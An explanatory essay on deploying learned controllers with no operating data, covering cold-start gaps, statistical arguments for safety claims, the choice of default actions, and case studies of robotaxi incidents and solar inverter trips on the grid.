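# Deploying a learned controller safely before it has any operating data

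## What a controller lacks on its first day

A learned controller is a program that runs a machine by a rule learned from data or trial and error, not written by hand. Engineers have built such programs to point satellites, balance power grids, dose insulin, drive cars and move robot arms, and an agent built on a language model does something similar when it operates software. Each has a first day, when someone switches it on in a machine, at a site or for a patient where nobody has yet watched it work. Cold start is the period in which a controller acts with little or no data from the place where it is deployed.

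Operating data are observations of the real system under real use, so they only accumulate once the system is running. The controller has to act before then. A car rolling towards a wall needs a command immediately, and sending none has consequences too. The people responsible therefore have to decide beforehand what the controller may do, using substitutes for the data such as a simulation or a simple behaviour they already trust. How good a substitute is depends on what exactly is missing, and "no history" can mean several things.

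### The control loop

A hypothetical warehouse cart carries pallets between shelves, and a learned controller sets its speed many times a second. The *state* is everything about the cart and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including its position, speed, load and distance to the nearest obstacle. The controller receives only an *observation*, which consists of the sensor readings. In this example, those are a laser range reading and a wheel speed, both slightly wrong. The controller uses a rule, called the *policy*, to compute an *action* from the observation, which here is the next speed command. The motors and brakes carry out the command, the cart moves, and the sensors take new readings.

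Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, compress this loop into one line:

x(t+1) = φ(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t))

The function φ represents the physics. It gives the next state from the present state x, the action that the policy π assigns to x, and a disturbance w that nobody controls, such as a person stepping out of an aisle. In this formula, the policy receives the true state. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) separates the physical state from the record that the learner can see. This distinction is more useful for a cold start, because the record may not contain the quantity that determines safety. For the cart, that quantity is its braking deceleration. The operator knows only that full braking on this floor slows the cart by between 2 and 5 metres per second squared, and no sensor can narrow that range until the cart brakes.

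The loop also needs a score for harm. In a common arrangement, used in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), each step yields a reward for getting the job done and a separate *cost* for doing damage. The policy should collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost, the average over all possible chance outcomes, within a budget. (The paper's total includes a discount factor that makes later costs count for less.) If the cart incurs a cost of 1 for every collision and has a budget of 0.01 per run, then, ignoring the discount, it is allowed an average of one collision per hundred runs.

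Such a limit gives only a statistical guarantee and does not forbid any individual violation, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) contrasts it with a rule that no step may ever break the constraint, and with a rule that the whole run must stay safe with at least a stated probability. When every collision counts equally toward the limit, the limit also caps the probability of a collision, since that probability cannot exceed the expected number of collisions. When severe collisions count for more, the limit is less closely tied to that probability, and a cart can stay within it by having frequent light collisions or a rare heavy one. Because the limit applies only to the average, the heavy collision could happen on the first morning.

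### Why nobody can stop a reflex in time

*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines a data-driven controller as a policy whose parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, come from data. The cart's controller is learned in this sense. A programmer could have written the rule "within four metres of an obstacle, slow to walking pace", and a colleague could have checked it. In a network, the same behaviour, if present, is spread over thousands of weights, and the practical way to find out what the cart does at four metres is to run it.

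A controller's response is a *reflex* when it follows directly from the current sensor readings, without deliberation or human approval. Wendl and colleagues tested their method on a remote-controlled race car that receives a command every 17 milliseconds (60 hertz). A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, and the car receives a dozen commands in that time. A human supervisor can stop the car after a bad command or retrain the network that evening, but can't block the command before it takes effect. Any safeguard that blocks commands must already be part of the control loop and run as fast as the controller. Some robots also carry out several actions per decision. The arm controller in *M2AdaptVLA* (2026) predicts 32 actions and carries out 16 of them before it decides again.

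Even a controller that learned instantly from each mistake could learn too late. Saligrama defines a *commitment* as the first action after which no safe continuation remains under some model that the evidence has not yet ruled out. The observation produced by that action arrives too late to justify it. For example, the cart's stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its braking deceleration. At 3 metres per second, it needs 0.9 metres to stop if the floor allows a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, and 2.25 metres if the floor allows only 2. If the cart is moving towards a shelf two metres away when it first brakes, the braking would show which floor it is on, but on the poor floor it would already be unable to avoid the shelf.

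### Empty memory

Many controllers use recent measurements as well as current ones. The navigation robot in *EIDA* (2026), for example, feeds its policy a short history of velocity estimates, which the software clears at the start of every episode (one run of the task). Suppose the cart does the same with its recent wheel speeds, so that the network can infer how slowly the cart responds under today's load. At switch-on there are no recent wheel speeds. If the software fills the empty slots with zeros, the input describes a cart that has been standing still, which is false if somebody has just restarted the controller on a moving cart. *M2AdaptVLA* handles missing history by setting the force readings from before the start to zero and masking them, which marks them as absent.

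An empty memory hurts some controllers much more than others. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) reports a test of recurrent controllers, which carry an internal memory from step to step. With that memory held at zero for the first 100 steps of each episode, the simulated robots performed weakly, then climbed back to their usual reward. In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies that improve over successive attempts by consulting a memory of earlier ones. When they blanked that memory throughout a simulated trial, the success rate stayed near zero. A policy that has come to rely on its memory can evidently do worse without it than a policy that never had one.

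Their trials on a real arm point the same way, though weakly. The ordinary policy picked up a starfruit in 40.0% of runs. The policy with a memory did so in 26.7% of runs on its first attempt, when the memory was empty, and in 66.7% on its fourth. For an apple, the figures were 46.7%, 40.0% and 60.0%. Each figure comes from 15 runs, so the first-attempt deficit is two runs for the starfruit and one for the apple, and with grapes the first attempt did slightly better than the ordinary policy. The trials are therefore better evidence for the later gain than for the initial dip.

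An empty memory is the easiest of these gaps to fill. *SeedPolicy* (2026) starts every episode from an initial memory optimised in training along with the rest of the network. Shi and colleagues loaded the history of one simulated run into another run of the same task, and initial success rose from about 0.55 to 0.7 on one task and from 0.65 to 0.85 on another. The history has to suit the task, though. In *RecastVLA* (2026), a memory carried over from a different group of tasks did not help by itself. A simpler option for the cart's operator is to let it creep for a few seconds until the memory slots hold real readings. The memory is empty again at every restart, even after years of service.

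### Unknown parameters

Even if the controller's memory is full of data from slow driving, the cart's braking could still be anywhere between 2 and 5. Years of data from the same model of cart in other warehouses wouldn't settle it either, because none of it would measure braking on this floor, with these wheels and this dust.

Wendl and colleagues represent this ignorance as a set of plausible models and require the cautious initial policy to stay within its cost budget under every one. For the cart, each deceleration in the interval is one model, and the lowest, 2, determines the safe speed. Safety therefore depends heavily on the ends of the interval. If oil has reduced the true deceleration to 1.5, the cart may still hit the shelf under a policy that is safe for all values between 2 and 5.

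Somebody has to supply that range, or data from which to build one. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls safety without any prior knowledge an ill-defined problem, so it assumes some initial data. For a walking robot, its method required 4 million recorded interactions before safe learning could begin, and these were collected without any safety constraint. Such a method moves the danger to the data collection stage, which helps only if the data can be collected somewhere harmless.

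A controller can learn an unknown parameter by measuring it, and with the cart it can do so safely. Saligrama analyses a similar case, a vehicle that approaches a wall with a braking efficiency known only to within an interval. It enters at a speed that would be safe even at the lowest efficiency, brakes as hard as it can, records the deceleration and returns to the start. Each stop is safe and informative, so the vehicle can repeat the test and enter faster as the estimate becomes more certain. His counterexample is a device with a fixed thermal allowance and an unknown degree of wear. Every command that would reveal the wear also uses up some of the allowance, so the controller can gather only limited evidence before exceeding what a worn unit could survive, however long the device runs.

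### No safety record

Suppose the cart's memory is full and a technician has measured its braking at 3.4. The people deciding whether to run it among staff still have no basis for deciding, because neither fact shows what the learned policy does when shrink-wrap scatters the laser or two people cross at once. They lack a count of how often this policy has led to harm in similar conditions.

A good training score is a poor replacement for that count. Curcio and colleagues took ready-made policies for simulated walking and hopping robots from a public library and checked whether each kept its robot out of unsafe conditions, such as a fall. A policy passed if they could conclude with 99% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of randomly drawn scenarios. Of the 25 policies, 19 did not pass. Training had rewarded the robots for staying healthy but had not forbidden falls, so the result is less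 surprising than it looks, and a pass-or-fail check does not show whether a policy fell in 2% of scenarios or in half. Still, these were finished policies running in the simulator they were built for, an advantage that a cart on a new floor does not have.

Only trials of the policy that will actually run can fill this gap. Curcio and colleagues distinguish *safe exploration*, avoiding failures while the controller is still learning, from *safe deployment*, ensuring that the finished policy meets its specification before it starts work. A cart that keeps learning in the warehouse needs both, and after each update to its weights, part of the operator's record comes from an older controller.

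### What simulation may be asked to do

A simulator is a program that computes φ, the physics of the loop, so a cart can crash ten thousand times overnight for only the cost of electricity. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a system behaves in the simulator and how it behaves in reality. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes several sources of this gap, including simulated physics with wrong parameters or a missing mechanism, training that omits situations the machine will meet, and a simulator that counts something as a success when it would fail in practice. For the cart, these could be too much simulated grip, no wet patches in training, and a "delivery" that leaves the pallet half off its shelf. Friction, contact and motor delays are among the hardest discrepancies to remove, according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026). The cart's operator does not know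 the friction. A closed loop amplifies any error, because each slightly wrong step becomes the starting point of the next.

Engineers can still use simulation in four ways during a cold start. They can train the controller in it, as with the satellite controller LeLaR. The race car of Wendl and colleagues also began with a policy made in a simulator, then roughly doubled its reward on the real track while staying within its safety limit. Engineers can also use simulation for testing, as in the check on the walking robots. A third use is to form a *prior*, a probability distribution that represents what people believe before any real trials. For example, they might use a thousand simulated stops to estimate how often the cart overruns, then correct that estimate with real stops. Finally, they can simulate normal behaviour to create a *synthetic baseline* for setting alarms. *Conformal Safety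 Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) takes a similar approach to an aircraft with unknown flight parameters. It draws parameters at random from a known range, simulates a flight for each draw, and treats the real aircraft as one more draw.

One simulator error can spoil all four jobs. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the cart learns to brake late, passes its tests anyway, starts work with an optimistic prior, and has late braking included in the baseline for its alarms.

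## What can be claimed before any real trial

A first week without collisions is too little evidence for the cart's operator to tell the warehouse staff that fewer than one delivery run in a thousand ends in a collision. It supports only a much weaker claim.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose that every run ends in a collision with the same probability p and that no run affects another. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians claim a failure rate below p "with 95% confidence" when a cart that fails at rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of staying clean for that long. The shortest record that is good enough comes from solving

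(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1/1000, the two logarithms are −2.9957 and −0.0010005. Their ratio is 2,994.2, so the operator needs 2,995 clean runs. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is about 3/p, or 3,000 here. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After n clean runs, the operator can likewise rule out failure rates above about 3/n. If the cart made 50 clean runs in its first week, the operator can rule out rates above about 6%, which is sixty times the rate they hope to claim.

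One collision raises the number of runs required from 2,995 to about 4,740. If the operator then retrains the network to prevent another collision, the retrained network has no runs of its own.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Three thousand runs down the same dry aisle on quiet Sundays mostly repeat one test. Salako and Zhao (2022) drop this assumption in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. They add a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed, and the assessor has to state how likely it is that the runs are dependent.

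### Road deaths, then and now

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

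Proving an improvement takes far more driving. If a fleet truly caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, it would have to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of a statistically significant result, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Testing for more common events takes much less driving: 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety with respect to deaths before they went on sale.

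By the end of June 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the 2016 figure of 275 million. That doesn't settle the question of deaths, because the 275 million miles must be free of them. *Data*, a news report from Tucson, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The human benchmark includes deaths regardless of who caused them, so this one counts too, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities.

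For more common harms, the record now supports strong claims. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 82%. Waymo calculated these figures itself from crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It puts the reduction at 81% for injury crashes and 68% for all crashes serious enough to report to the police. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for them.

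Waymo pools the miles from successive software releases, so this record is not specific to any one version. The record also accumulated only after the company removed the drivers, so Waymo had to base that decision on other evidence.

### Starting from a prior

The 95% in the rule of three means that a cart with a failure rate above the rule's bound would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The operator would rather know the probability that this cart's failure rate is below the bound. Bayesian inference can give that probability, but it needs a prior for the failure rate, which it then updates with each run.

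The beta distribution Beta(a, b) gives a failure rate x a probability density proportional to x^(a−1) (1 − x)^(b−1). After k collisions in n runs, Bayes' theorem multiplies this density by x^k (1 − x)^(n−k). The result is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so the analyst only has to add the collisions to a and the clean runs to b. Before the first run, both counts are zero, so the distribution is still the Beta(a, b) that the analyst chose.

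The choice of prior can matter a great deal. A cautious analyst might start from Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. A colleague who knows that the same model of cart has made 998 clean runs in another warehouse might count them as if they had happened here and start from Beta(1, 999). Both positions are defensible. Before any trial, the analyst's prior gives a 0.1% probability that the failure rate is below 1/1000, and the colleague's gives 63%. After 100 clean runs, the probabilities are still only 9.6% and 67%. After 5,000, both are above 99%, and the choice of prior makes little difference.

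Even priors meant to express ignorance give different results. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which some regulatory guidance recommends, gives 2%, while the uniform prior gives 0.1%. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object to such ready-made distributions because they add unjustified assumptions, which heavily influence the conclusion when few or no failures have been recorded.

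### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and others developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference for conventional systems such as nuclear protection software. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues extended it to road vehicles, which do sometimes fail. The assessor states only a few beliefs about the failure rate. Infinitely many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

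Suppose the operator is 90% sure that the cart meets its design target of at most one collision in 10,000 runs, and has no other prior belief about the collision rate. The claim to support is still that this rate is below 1/1000. If the record is clean, the worst prior consistent with the operator's belief puts 90% of its probability at exactly 1/10,000, the highest rate that meets the target. It puts the other 10% just above 1/1000 because, of the rates that make the claim false, those give the cart the best chance of a clean record.

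The rest is a matter of odds. Before any runs, the odds that the claim is true are 9 to 1. Each clean run multiplies them by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The operator gets there after 830 clean runs. With other starting beliefs, the same calculation gives:

| Belief beforehand that the rate is at most 1/10,000 | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence in a rate below 1/1000 |
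|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road deaths, using a design target a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure that the cars meet this target needs 69 million miles without a death to claim that they are at least as safe as humans. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million, well above Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

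Under this method, the operator can never claim a rate below 1/10,000, however many clean runs the cart makes, because the stated belief allows the whole 90% to lie at exactly 1/10,000.

The worst prior depends on the question being asked. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that reusing the worst prior for one question to answer another always errs towards optimism. Suppose the operator wants to know the expected collision rate before any runs. The two-point prior above gives about 1.9 in 10,000. But the stated belief also allows the remaining 10% of the probability to fall on a cart that crashes on every run, which makes the expected rate about 1 in 10.

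The last row of the table is the easiest to criticize. An operator who starts out 95% sure needs no runs at all, so the method returns the number that went in. It is conservative about the shape of the prior, but it takes the 95% on trust, and a team that wants to launch has a reason to set that number high. Zhao and colleagues reply that an assessor can justify one limited belief, for instance from the results of similar projects, much more easily than a whole distribution. Other people can then see the belief and dispute it, and if it is weak, the method requires more testing than the classical formula does. This is a good argument against using a full beta prior, which has the same influence and is harder to dispute. But it doesn't help much before the first run, when the operator's case is only as good as the evidence behind that initial belief.

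### Evidence available on the first day

Some of that evidence can come from physics. If a limiter holds the cart to 0.5 metres per second, the cart stops within about 6 centimetres once it starts braking, even on the worst floor in the operator's range. This argument carries over to the new warehouse if the floor is within that range and the limiter works whatever the network commands. It bounds the severity of a collision more than the frequency, because people can still walk into a slow cart. Physics also limits how much safety anyone can claim. Zhao and colleagues assume that the death rate per mile cannot be below 10⁻¹⁵, since a tyre or an engine can fail on a highway even if the software is perfect.

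Records from similar machines are worth more but are easier to misuse. The 998 runs in the other warehouse count in full only if the software, floors and foot traffic match, and if both sites count the same events as collisions. If the analyst gives each of those runs half weight, her 63% drops to 39%. Waymo's figures show how much a change of site can matter even within one company. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own count of injury crashes, which runs to 2026, shows a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). The two counts cover different periods and different kinds of crash. Anyone using one city's percentage to forecast another's would have reached a different forecast depending on which kind of crash they counted.

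An earlier version of the same controller also counts as a similar machine. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of the conservative method that use a vehicle's safe operation before a software change as evidence for the changed vehicle, assuming the change was an improvement. That is a strong assumption for a retrained network, because new training can fix one behaviour and spoil another. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that strong prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount, but still calls for some road testing of every software version.

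Testing parts separately works well when the parts are simple. Kalra and Paddock point out that engineers can certify an airbag in a laboratory because they can define and recreate its operating conditions. For a learned controller, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior belief on a simple safety subsystem, such as an emergency stop with no learned parts, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods. Suppose the cart's network needs the emergency stop in one run out of 100, and the stop fails once in 100 uses. Multiplying the two gives one collision in 10,000 runs, the operator's target. The multiplication is valid only if the stop is no more likely to fail in the situations where the network needs it. If both rely on the same laser, shrink-wrap that blinds the laser affects both. The network also determines which situations the stop has to handle, so a stop that engineers tested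 at walking pace may not work when the network takes corners at 3 metres per second.

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, used evidence about the car's parts to answer Kalra and Paddock. He proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags keep most crashes from becoming fatal and driverless cars still have them. On Kalra and Paddock's figures for reported crashes, that cuts the failure-free miles needed from 275 million to 1.6 million. The method works if driverless crashes are fatal about as often as human ones. A car that crashed rarely but at high speed could pass his test and still kill more people than human drivers do. Simulated runs can also support a prior, but they should count for less when the operator has less reason to trust the simulator.

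The operator can also make a more limited claim, because a belief too weak to support one about the cart's whole working life may still support one about its first days. If the operator is 90% sure that the cart meets the 1/10,000 target, the probability that the first 100 runs are all free of collisions is at least 0.9 × 0.9999^100, or 89%, even if a cart that misses the target always crashes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a staged scheme for road vehicles, "confidence bootstrapping", that uses lower bounds of this kind to keep exposure small at first and recalculates them as safe operation accumulates. The chance of at least one collision in the cart's first 100 runs could still be as high as 11%, which is a good reason to schedule them for when the aisles are empty.

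## Choosing the default action

Running the cart in empty aisles limits the damage a bad command can do, but the operator must also choose a *default policy*, a simple response that takes over when the learned controller is absent, in doubt or overruled. The operator must make this choice even if a safety filter switches to the default policy automatically.

A warehouse cart can usually stop safely, but an airliner in flight can't, and an insulin pump can do so only for a while. Even a machine that is safe at rest can cause harm by stopping if traffic is moving around it or people depend on what it supplies.

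### Four kinds of default

Stopping is a suitable default for a machine that is harmless at rest and has room to stop. A cart moving at 3 metres per second on the worst floor in the operator's range cannot stop in time if it starts braking one metre from a shelf. Where the cart stops also matters, because it is a hazard in front of a fire exit, or on a ramp if its brakes release when the power fails. Some processes also continue after the controller stops. For example, insulin under the skin keeps lowering a person's glucose for hours after the pump stops.

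Holding the last safe output works for short gaps. If the laser gives no reading for a tenth of a second, the cart can keep its speed and travel 30 centimetres blind. Over two seconds it would travel 6 metres. A hold assumes that little changes while it lasts, so it needs a time limit and another default to take over afterwards. It is most dangerous in the middle of a manoeuvre, because a cart that keeps its steering angle past the end of a bend will turn into the shelving.

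The operator can also hand control back to whatever ran the machine before. Suppose the warehouse already has a simple controller that follows a painted line at walking pace. Handing back to it assumes that it still works, has current readings and was designed for this kind of situation. Even if all of this holds, its first command may be violent. Many conventional controllers add up past errors and correct for the total, which can keep growing if the controller sits idle for an hour while the learned controller drives. Engineers avoid this by making the idle controller track the commands being sent to the machine.

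A person can judge situations that no fallback program covers, but needs time to understand the scene. If that takes five seconds, a cart still moving at 3 metres per second travels 15 metres. Handing over to a person therefore requires a safe action for the machine to take while it waits, and enough people to help all the machines that may need it at once.

The remaining option is to keep operating with cautious values drawn from a population of similar machines or patients. The cart could start with a speed limit that has proved safe in every other warehouse, less a margin. This assumes that the new site resembles the others and that the operator knows which direction is cautious. For a cart, slower is more cautious, but too much and too little insulin are both dangerous, and a dose that is cautious for almost everyone else may be too much for a person who is unusually sensitive to it.

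### The minimal risk condition

Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if a failure leaves it in a state that stays safe without further control. For example, air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst hose applies them. A *fail-operational* system keeps performing its essential function after a failure, though often less well, usually because it has duplicate parts. An airliner needs this because it has no such safe state until it lands.

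A road car is usually safer stopped than moving, but not in the fast lane of a motorway, and reaching the hard shoulder takes several more seconds of working sensors, steering and brakes. SAE J3016, the standard terminology for automated driving, calls the end state a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is misleading, because the term means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest level available.

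His case is a collision in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A driverless taxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise and a human-driven Nissan were crossing a junction side by side. The Nissan hit a pedestrian who had stopped in its lane and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked only at the last moment, struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath.

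A twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. Its collision detector had classified the crash as a side impact, so the software began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It might have continued for 100 feet, but her trapped body made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a fault in the car's motion, and the car stopped. Cruise's remote staff had connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then.

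Pulling over makes sense because a car that stays in its lane risks another collision from behind. That reason is weaker at the scene of a crash, when the car has just lost track of a pedestrian in front of it. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least an override from remote staff before it moved again. It had already stopped, which it could do without knowing where the woman was. Pulling over was safe only if she was clear of the car, and its sensors had just failed to establish that.

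Cruise then made it harder for others to learn from the event. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Cruise played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but the internet connections often failed, and the company did not point out the dragging to its regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

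### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. The outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars were programmed to treat a junction with a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes request confirmation from a person that it was safe to go, and it waited for the answer. With so many signals dark, requests came in faster than people could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and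 brought them back to their depots in waves.

A queue like this can grow quickly even when nothing has gone wrong with any individual car or person. If 20 people each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, the delays are short. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour a new request has 600 others ahead of it and waits 15 minutes.

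Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, "out of an abundance of caution", and they worked during smaller outages. They were a reasonable default for a small fleet with little experience, but they became dangerous as the fleet grew. Waymo has since begun sending its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

That reduces the number of questions in the next power cut, but it doesn't settle what the cars would do in a different kind of disaster. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and communications as well as traffic lights, so cars might be unable to request help. Some of the stalled taxis were also blocking each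 other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observed that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats every car as independent.

### The Blue Cut fire

The electricity grid has a longer public record of defaults that protected one device but harmed the system around it. The devices were inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the grid's alternating current. These inverters followed fixed settings rather than learned ones, but they too responded automatically.

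On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused 15 short circuits, or *faults*, on high-voltage lines. Protective equipment cleared each one in less than 60 milliseconds, as it should. After the fault at 11:45 in the morning, solar plants across a wide area stopped supplying 1,178 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes and enforces reliability rules for the grid, investigated. Its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) found that the inverters had stopped because of their own settings, and that the fault had not cut off any of the plants.

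Inverters cut off about 700 megawatts because they measured the grid's frequency incorrectly. The voltage on a North American grid completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz), and the inverters were set to disconnect, or *trip*, within 10 milliseconds if the frequency fell to 57 hertz or lower. The western grid's frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz that day. But a fault can make the voltage wave jump to a different point in its cycle, and an instrument that measures over a very short time registers that jump as a change in frequency.

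To see the size of the error, suppose a simplified meter counts cycles over a sixtieth of a second, and during that time the wave slips back by 18 degrees, a twentieth of a cycle. The meter counts 0.95 of a cycle instead of 1, so it reads 0.95 × 60 = 57 hertz. Over five seconds, the same slip would change the reading by only 0.01 hertz. The inverters' limit of 10 milliseconds was shorter than one full cycle, which takes 16.7 milliseconds. Manufacturers later fed recordings of the fault into their inverters and reproduced the false reading in one model. The remedy was to make that model wait for five seconds of low frequency before tripping.

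Low voltage caused the loss of about another 450 megawatts. Many inverters stayed connected but stopped supplying current whenever the voltage fell below 90% of its normal value, which engineers call *momentary cessation*. The fault lasted about 42 milliseconds, but these inverters took around two minutes to return to full output. Those that had tripped waited about five minutes before reconnecting. A separate protection against excess current tripped inverters supplying roughly 100 megawatts more. The three figures are approximate and add up to slightly more than the measured loss.

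These precautions make sense for the owner of one inverter, who loses a few minutes of sales but avoids electrical conditions that might damage the device. But they come at a bad time for the grid, where generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. When generation drops suddenly, the frequency falls across the whole grid, and if it falls far enough, automatic relays cut off some customers to save the rest of the system. The 2016 loss was too small to trigger those relays, but in NERC's simulations, one fault could push the voltage below 90% at inverters supplying about 7,200 megawatts, six times the amount lost that morning.

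### Two standards for two kinds of network

Manufacturers had taken many of these settings from IEEE 1547, a 2003 standard for generators of up to 10 megawatts on local distribution lines. One of its main aims was to prevent *islanding*, in which solar panels keep a stretch of line live after the utility has disconnected it, endangering repair crews. Generators prevent this by shutting down as soon as they detect a disturbance. PRC-024-2, NERC's standard for large plants on the high-voltage grid, instead requires plants to stay connected through specified disturbances, because the whole system needs their power.

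Each rule suits its own network, but large solar plants ended up under both. The electrical code required their developers to buy inverters with UL 1741 safety certification, which used tests largely from IEEE 1547. Developers could therefore comply with the code only by installing equipment that conflicted with NERC's standard. A table in PRC-024-2 added to the problem by listing "instantaneous trip" beside frequencies of 57 hertz and below. NERC meant that a plant may disconnect at those frequencies if it has to protect its equipment, but manufacturers read it as an instruction to disconnect immediately.

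The 2018 revision of IEEE 1547 added requirements to stay connected, but the two sides still disagree about pausing. *Photovoltaic Inverter Momentary Cessation* (Pierre, Elkhatib and Hoke) explains that the revised standard requires one category of inverters on distribution lines to pause when the voltage is low and allows the others to, whereas NERC's guideline asks large plants to keep supplying current throughout. Pausing is a compromise because it stops the current during the fault, which addresses the utility's worry about local lines, and is meant to restore it quickly afterwards.

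The speed of that return is decisive. Pierre and colleagues simulated a fault on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, with solar supplying 40% of the power. The more slowly the inverters recovered, the further the frequency fell and the more customers the relays cut off. In the slowest cases, the solar power returned after demand had dropped, so the frequency overshot and other generators tripped. When the inverters waited a full second before starting to recover, blackouts were likely. Oahu's grid is small and more fragile than a continental one, but Pierre and colleagues expect similar results on larger systems as solar power grows.

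### What happened after the warning

After the frequency fix, no inverter tripped on a false frequency reading when another wildfire caused two faults near Los Angeles on 9 October 2017. Solar output still fell by 682 megawatts after the first fault and 937 megawatts after the second. The *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (NERC and WECC, 2018) attributes most of the tripping to voltage spikes that lasted less than one cycle. Once again, many inverters were set to disconnect at the edge of the permitted range.

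The same event shows how handing back to an existing controller can go wrong. During a fault, each inverter controls its own output independently of the plant controller. Once the voltage had recovered, the plant controller resumed control and applied its usual limit on how fast output may rise. That limit helps to balance supply and demand in ordinary operation, but here it slowed the return of power that the grid had just lost. For inverters that lose track of the voltage wave, NERC and WECC recommended a different default, which is to hold the last synchronized position and keep supplying current until they can track the wave again. A hold is suitable here because faults are so short.

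On 10 April 2023, nine solar plants in Utah cut their output by 921 megawatts after a fault, more than half of the local utility's solar output at the time. NERC had already described every cause in earlier reports. NERC and WECC's *2023 Southwest Utah Disturbance* (2023) traced some of the tripping to protection against islanding. The utilities' connection rules usually did not mention this protection, so installers applied the factory settings, which suited distribution lines. Nobody checked them afterwards. At one plant, all but two inverters had the settings for riding through voltage disturbances switched off, although the owner expected them to be on.

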